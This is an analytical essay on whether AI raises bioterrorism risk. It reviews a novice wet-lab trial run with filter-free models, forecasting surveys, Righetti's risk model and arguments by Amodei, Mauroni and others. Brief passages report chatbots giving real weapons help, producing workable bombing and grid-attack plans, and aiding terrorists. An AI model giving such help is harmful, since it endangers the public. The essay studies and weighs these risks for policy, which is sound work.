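In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Their non-profit, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either only the internet or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks that together represent making a virus from its known sequence. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

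Four of the 77 participants with AI models (5.2 per cent) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Those with AI thought it less helpful by the end than they had in the second week, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

The trial is good evidence against a large effect from those models, but nine successes are too few to rule out a modest benefit. On the core tasks, the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of participants with models completed the step than of those without. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about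 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

A fully equipped laboratory made the work easier, and nobody had to buy materials discreetly or hide what they were doing. But the novices had only eight weeks and no colleagues, and the models they used are now more than a year old. The results still support Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley's view, because models that let beginners outscore experts in the computer study did not help many more of them complete the laboratory work.

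### The forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has run most of the recent surveys. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took place between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions, and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialised in biological risk. They made individual forecasts, then joined teams and tried to persuade each other.

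The biological-risk experts and the superforecasters tried to persuade each other, but they still disagreed about the chance that disease would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. In a separate survey at the end, the experts' median estimate was 1.01 per cent, while the superforecasters' was 0.012 per cent, more than eighty times lower. Only seven of the experts answered, and Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, warns that it had recruited partly through organisations concerned with existential risk. The two groups gave fairly similar answers when asked about particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons. Either some people's overall estimates were inconsistent with their estimates for these routes, or the experts had in mind a route that the organisers had not asked about.

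Leitenberg would have recognized the participants' reasons. Most counted only successful attacks, which made the base rate for mass killing by non-state groups zero, while others wanted to include attempts. Many doubted that anyone would choose a weapon so hard to aim when guns and bombs were available. But most teams expected technology to give more people access to dangerous pathogens.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

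Most participants expected AI to reach that score only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Forecasters who learn that a milestone came early may decide that it meant less than they had thought, so the experts' estimate had not necessarily become 1.5 per cent.

The experts also thought safeguards could reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required DNA companies to screen orders and customers. These estimates are opinions about measures nobody had yet tested at that scale, but they help explain why DNA screening attracted so much support.

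Before Active Site's results came out, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12 per cent of novices to finish with the internet alone and 27 per cent with AI. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent, and the superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 8 and 16 per cent. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn, but the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance.

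The forecasters had also estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | 7 biological-risk experts | Disease leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 1.01% |
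| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | Same | 0.012% |
| 2025 survey | 46 experts | Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 in 2028 | 0.3% |
| Before the trial result | 77 superforecasters and experts | Human-caused outbreak kills at least 100,000 or costs $1 trillion in 2028 | 0.3% |
| After the trial result | 65 of the same people | Same | 0.2% |

Only the last two rows show the same people answering the same question twice, and their estimates fell. Before the trial, this new panel's median was 0.3 per cent, the same as the earlier panel's, even though its question was slightly broader and o3 had by then passed the virology milestone that was expected to raise the risk fivefold. The differences between forecasters were much larger than the changes in their estimates. Before the trial, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a two-hundredfold range, which narrowed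 after they saw the result and each other's answers.

These estimates cover more than bioterrorism, because "human-caused" includes accidents such as laboratory leaks as well as attacks. They also cannot be compared directly with the surveys of 2005 and 2015. A constant risk of 0.3 per cent a year comes to about 3 per cent over a decade, far below the median ten-year estimate of 20 per cent in Senator Lugar's 2005 survey. But Lugar specified no death toll and asked a different set of people, so comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that fear had collapsed since 2005.

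The forecasters' median estimate for a large outbreak would rise to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. They did not expect that result soon. Their median forecast for success in the group with AI was 7 per cent in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030. These dates deserve some caution, because forecasters had earlier told the same institute that AI would reach a milestone after 2030 when it was about to reach it.

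### Peter Bergen and the AI executives

In a September 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, Peter Bergen argues that the Bush administration badly overrated terrorists' ability to use weapons of mass destruction. He notes that even the Islamic State, which had some 30,000 fighters and territory it could tax, produced only crude chemical weapons. Yet he thinks AI and synthetic biology could lower the barriers that stopped such groups. He cites scientists who used AI to design 16 new viruses, none of them dangerous to people, and a test of 27 AI models in which a third gave real help with making a weapon of mass destruction or planning a mass-casualty attack with one. He writes that the present danger feels real to him, not like "politicized hype", because "AI industry leaders, not politicians" are raising the alarm.

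In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening compulsory. The letter warned of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode, as quoted in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Two Washington think tanks organised the letter, and the other signatories included security experts from both parties, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), and former White House officials, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

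Politicians were also raising the alarm. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced a screening bill in February, four months before the letter. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* cites a second bipartisan bill and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which treats screening as a critical safeguard. In July the White House issued a policy on high-risk research that also covers dangers from AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the growing support for screening partly to rare bipartisan agreement on national security. Bergen's contrast is also wrong for the earlier period, since Joshua Lederberg and Ken Alibek were scientists.

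Executives are also not clearly more credible than politicians. A company that warns about its own product invites regulation and bad publicity, which is some reason to take it seriously. But the warning also advertises how powerful the product is, and the June letter asked Congress to regulate companies that sell DNA, not companies that sell AI. Several DNA manufacturers, including Twist Bioscience, signed it. Firms that already pay for screening would gain if their competitors had to do the same, and Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, among the risks. Some of these companies have joined what Mueller called the "terrorism industry", and their warnings need the same checking as earlier ones.

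The experiments provide a better reason than the one Bergen gave. The bag of sugar Cohen showed viewers in 1997 was not evidence that a terrorist could make anthrax, whereas researchers now publish results on how models and novices perform. According to the June letter, some AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures, and the virology test results support this. However, Active Site's novices had difficulty carrying out laboratory procedures.

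## Which arguments about who would attack have changed, and which have persisted?

Most arguments about bioterrorism since 1995 concern one of three quantities. Multiplying them gives the number of successful attacks to expect in a year:

expected attacks = people who want mass death × share of them who would choose biology × chance of success

Doubling any of the three factors doubles the risk, and if one is tiny, the risk can stay small even when the others grow.

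| Factor | Arguments for alarm | Arguments for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| People who want mass death | Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaida did, and one such person may be enough | Most terrorists want political results |
| Share who would choose biology | Publicity and easier methods could attract them | Guns, vehicles and bombs are simpler, and nobody can aim a contagious disease |
| Chance of success | Mail-order DNA and AI lower the barriers | Laboratory work needs tacit knowledge, and an attacker must get every step right |

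Joshua Lederberg's warning after the Tokyo attack was about the first factor, while the sceptics' reply was about the third. The recent trials of novices using AI also measure only the third.

The formula is easy to misuse because the chance of success must be estimated for the people who would actually try. If the people who want mass death can't do laboratory work, multiplying averages for the whole population overstates the risk.

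### Righetti's estimate

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, estimated values for a longer version of this formula. Righetti looked at a single scenario, in which one person or a group of up to five makes a contagious virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

He began with everyone who has a relevant education and enough money for equipment. He estimated how many of them could make the virus in a working laboratory, and how many of those could also get the materials and avoid the police. He then estimated intent, meaning the share who would spend at least a month trying in a given year. Finally, he put the chance that a release grows into an epidemic at one in five.

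He estimated that about 89,000 people could make such a virus today and that the chance of an epidemic is 0.15 per cent a year. He then supposed that future AI would enable another 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would also help them plan an attack competently. Without new safeguards, he estimated, this would raise the number of capable people to 981,000 and the chance of an epidemic to 1.0 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range of 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave median estimates of 0.1 per cent without the AI and 0.6 per cent with it. Active Site's trial found no sign that models from mid-2025 had given novices a gain of the size he supposed.

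Intent is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. From past cases, Righetti estimated that in thirty years about two people with science degrees might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they had been able to. He also assumed that such attempts are as common worldwide as known attempts to assassinate American presidents, which gave a rate ten times higher. In another method, he combined the number of people whose beliefs might justify mass killing with the share of extremists who act on their beliefs. He surveyed experts and superforecasters too, but he found some of their answers unreasonably high and treated the survey as an upper limit. He settled on three attempts a year per hundred million science graduates, and ten times that rate for people with doctorates in laboratory biology. He says the true rates could be ten times higher or lower.

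In the AI scenario, he also doubled the rate of intent for everyone without such a doctorate. That is reasonable, since people are more likely to attempt something that looks quick and achievable. Multiplying his central figures gives roughly an eightfold rise in risk with the doubling, but only a fivefold rise without it.

The same figures imply that AI would change who carries out most attacks. Biologists with doctorates account for about 70 per cent of the attacks Righetti expects under present conditions, but people without a doctorate account for more than four-fifths in the AI scenario.

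### From al-Qaida to the lone novice

In the decade after 1995, officials worried mostly about al-Qaida, cults and hostile states, and they talked most about anthrax. AI companies now focus on an untrained individual with a contagious virus. This is a change of emphasis, since contagious viruses and lone attackers were already concerns. The Dark Winter exercise involved smallpox, and the thriller that alarmed President Clinton was about a scientist acting alone.

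In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a sealed container of test tubes to a briefing for officials next door to the West Wing. According to *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026), he said that a chatbot had supplied the recipe and that the tubes held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly. Like William Cohen's bag of sugar, the container made the danger vivid but did not show that an untrained person could make such a weapon.

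Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so an attacker has to make a lot of it and disperse it well. A contagious virus spreads by itself, so a single person who could make one would be much more dangerous. But contagion also deters attackers who want to protect their own side. Righetti notes that al-Qaida and the Islamic State steered their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which would not spread back to their own people.

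Byman and Margolis (2026), in *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026*, find that the terrorist threat inside the United States comes mainly from lone actors and loose networks, often with unusual mixtures of beliefs. In the Middle East and Africa, they consider affiliates of al-Qaida and the Islamic State the greatest threat, and many organised groups, especially in Africa, are growing stronger. The American pattern is a reason to pay attention to individuals, though most have shown no interest in biology.

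The fear that technology could let one person do great harm is much older than AI chatbots. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, described it in his 2000 essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale work. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, he argued, and he expected "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

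Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, quotes this passage in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, and argues that anyone able to release a plague today is probably a molecular biologist with a doctorate, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. He says such people rarely want to kill strangers, and the "disturbed loner" who does usually lacks the discipline to learn how. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the abilities of a trained virologist. He acknowledges exceptions to the pattern, including Bruce Ivins and Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who mailed bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years.

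Righetti's figures seem to contradict this, because he estimates that biologists with doctorates are ten times as likely to try as other science graduates. He reasons that biologists are more aware of the option and more confident that it would work. Both views could be right, since biologists may be less likely than other people to want mass death, as Amodei thinks, while the few who do want it are much more likely to think of using a virus. Nobody has good data on either point. Amodei's argument depends on AI making angry people without training more likely to succeed, and on those people choosing biology once they could use it.

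### Guns, vehicles and explosives

So far, almost no attackers have used biological weapons, and simpler methods have killed more people than the 2001 anthrax letters did. In 2016 Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub. On New Year's Day 2025 a man with a truck killed 14 people in New Orleans. The anthrax letters killed five, even though the FBI's suspect was an expert on anthrax. This record is a poor guide to the worst a virus could do, but a would-be killer choosing a weapon sees the same record.

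Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* that terrorists like tools that are cheap, easy to get and reliable. Their example is the Memopark, a Swiss pocket timer that reminded drivers when their parking was about to run out. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA found that it made a dependable bomb timer. Terrorists do experiment, but mostly by finding new uses for ordinary things and rarely with the latest science.

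However, Glazzard and colleagues also say that terrorists have rarely used chemical, biological or radiological weapons largely because they are so difficult to make and deploy. If so, the second factor in the formula partly depends on the third, since the difficulty of biological weapons leads people to choose guns instead. If AI made biological weapons much easier to make and deploy, people's past choices would be a poorer guide to their future ones.

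Even if biological attacks became easy, another reason to avoid them would remain. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Daniel Byman and Subrahmanian (2026) point out that even very violent groups have supporters whom they don't want to infect. Most such groups want political or symbolic effects and have shown little interest in mass-casualty biological attacks. Byman and Subrahmanian see more danger in cults and in people the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society at large and want it to collapse. These people have no supporters to protect, so the old argument about supporters does not apply to them.

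Byman and Subrahmanian describe terrorists as "capable adopters" of technology rather than pioneers, and there is now some direct evidence of how they use AI. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and members of the Islamic State had come to train them in person. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction. Juelich writes in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that they had begun using AI years earlier. A well-armed insurgent army is the kind of group least likely to need a biological weapon, so the interviews are better evidence about organised groups than about nihilists or loners.

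Cases involving individuals look similar so far. Indian investigators say the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about explosive devices. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) reports that Montreal police arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack and allege that AI played a part in the planning. In November the US Government Accountability Office found that four leading chatbots would produce workable plans for bombings and attacks on the electrical grid. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, conclude that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but the likelier ones only moderately worse.

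Skeptics have also long pointed out that many people have the skills to attack but never do. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet no biological attack in the country has killed more people than the 2001 anthrax letters. "Having the skill set doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon," Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer. This is good evidence that trained biologists rarely want to attack, but it doesn't show how many untrained people would attack if they could. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed still worried more about sophisticated attackers, such as a disgruntled virologist with AI, than about novices.

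Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. That is too few to tell whether lack of knowledge or something else has held attackers back.

The public record of attempts is longer but incomplete. One database Righetti used lists 130 attempts by terrorists to obtain biological agents, of which 26 succeeded. About eight cases of people in the United States pursuing ricin have become public this century, but some specialists told Righetti there were more than ten a year. Police do not have to publicise plots they stop, and people who give up may leave no trace. A government with access to secret files could therefore know much more about motive than academics do.

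AI companies can see some of this demand directly. Anthropic has acknowledged that users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). The journalist Mike Elgan's *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI* (2026) goes further and says that a misuse report Anthropic published in September describes attempts to develop biological weapons. But its opening examples are missiles, and its headline claims more than an attempt would show. A request to a chatbot may come from a curious student or a journalist, but a sustained attempt would be evidence that some AI users have the motive.

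### "The best objection"

In his essay, Amodei calls the gap between what AI makes possible and what bad actors are inclined to do "the best objection" to his argument, and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. A biological attack might infect the attacker, cannot easily target particular people and does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people. It would also take months of patient work, even with AI giving instructions at every step.

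Sceptics such as Brian Jenkins had been raising versions of this objection for decades. Amodei's remark more fairly describes the argument about chatbots, which has mostly concerned what the models can do. He also applies the objection to disturbed individuals, whereas the older sceptics were usually thinking of organised groups.

Righetti's most important point may be about patience. He compared bomb plots, earlier biological cases and forecasts to estimate how long would-be attackers keep trying. He assumed that, of those willing to spend a month on a biological weapon, about a third would still be trying after three months and 8 per cent after a year. AI would therefore have to make the work much faster, as well as easier, to help most of them.

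Amodei replies that relying on attackers' reluctance is "very flimsy protection", because even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once". He argues that loners' motives can change for no reason, and that ideological terrorists can be patient, as the hijackers of 11 September were. Future biology might even allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which would appeal to killers who want to choose their victims.

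He is right that a rare motive can matter in a large enough population, but his reply leaves out how rarely it would lead to an epidemic. In Righetti's AI scenario, someone willing and able to release a virus comes along roughly once in twenty years, and one release in five grows into an epidemic. That means an epidemic about once a century on average, or a 10 per cent chance over ten years, compared with 1.5 per cent under present conditions. A 10 per cent risk would justify a great deal of prevention, but it is far from the near-certainty that "once" suggests. If intent were ten times lower, the chance would be about 1 per cent.

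Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaida both had the motive, but neither carried out a mass-casualty biological attack. This history supports part of Amodei's case, because both groups lacked the ability. His example of the hijackers is weaker. They were patient, but they used existing aircraft, and Righetti notes that al-Qaida was at first sceptical of the plan because of its scale and complexity.

Amodei says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he argues that the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and a few years. Gerald Epstein made a similar argument in 2005 about the spread of biotechnology. Amodei has more evidence, because Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that its models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. But that evidence concerns the third factor, and he has little evidence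 about motive that Epstein did not have.

### The five requirements, twenty years later

Al Mauroni, a longtime analyst of American policy on chemical and biological weapons, thinks the old sceptics' case still holds. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, he goes through Milton Leitenberg's five requirements and accepts that an AI model without safeguards could help an attacker handle, grow and store an organism and scale up production. He thinks obtaining the right strain and dispersing it remain big obstacles, and complains that warnings about AI always leave them out.

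Mauroni may have chosen the wrong two obstacles. Mail-order DNA may offer a way around the first, at least for someone with the skill to use it, and the second, dispersal, matters less for a disease that spreads by itself. Experts Righetti interviewed disagreed about dispersal, and some strongly denied that it would add much difficulty. Most of Active Site's novices failed at the hands-on work that Mauroni is willing to concede to AI. His conclusion may still be right for amateurs, but the difficulty of laboratory work is the better reason for it.

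Mauroni's argument about motive is stronger. He asks why a disturbed person would not simply buy a rifle at a gun show, and challenges those who warn of AI-assisted bioterrorism to name an existing terrorist group with such ambitions. The challenge works well against claims about organised groups, but it does not cover loners or groups whose work has gone unnoticed, as Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme had before 1995.

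Mauroni was responding partly to Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works on biosecurity at a British think tank. Like him, they object to AI companies' attention to a "lone wolf virus terrorist", but they want the companies to test for more dangers, including chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that are not contagious. Hersman and Nelson argue that states and organised groups get too little scrutiny, and that someone who uses AI to plan a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) similarly compares the fixation on engineered plagues to watching the sky for asteroids and falling down a manhole.

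Mauroni would rather spend the money on natural pandemics and laboratory security. Glazzard and colleagues also worry that attention to hypothetical catastrophes such as AI-enabled terrorism takes time away from other counterterrorism work. That objection is strongest against measures that work only if a lone novice attacks with a virus. DNA synthesis screening would also hinder a skilled group or a disgruntled virologist, so the case for it depends much less on who is most likely to attack.
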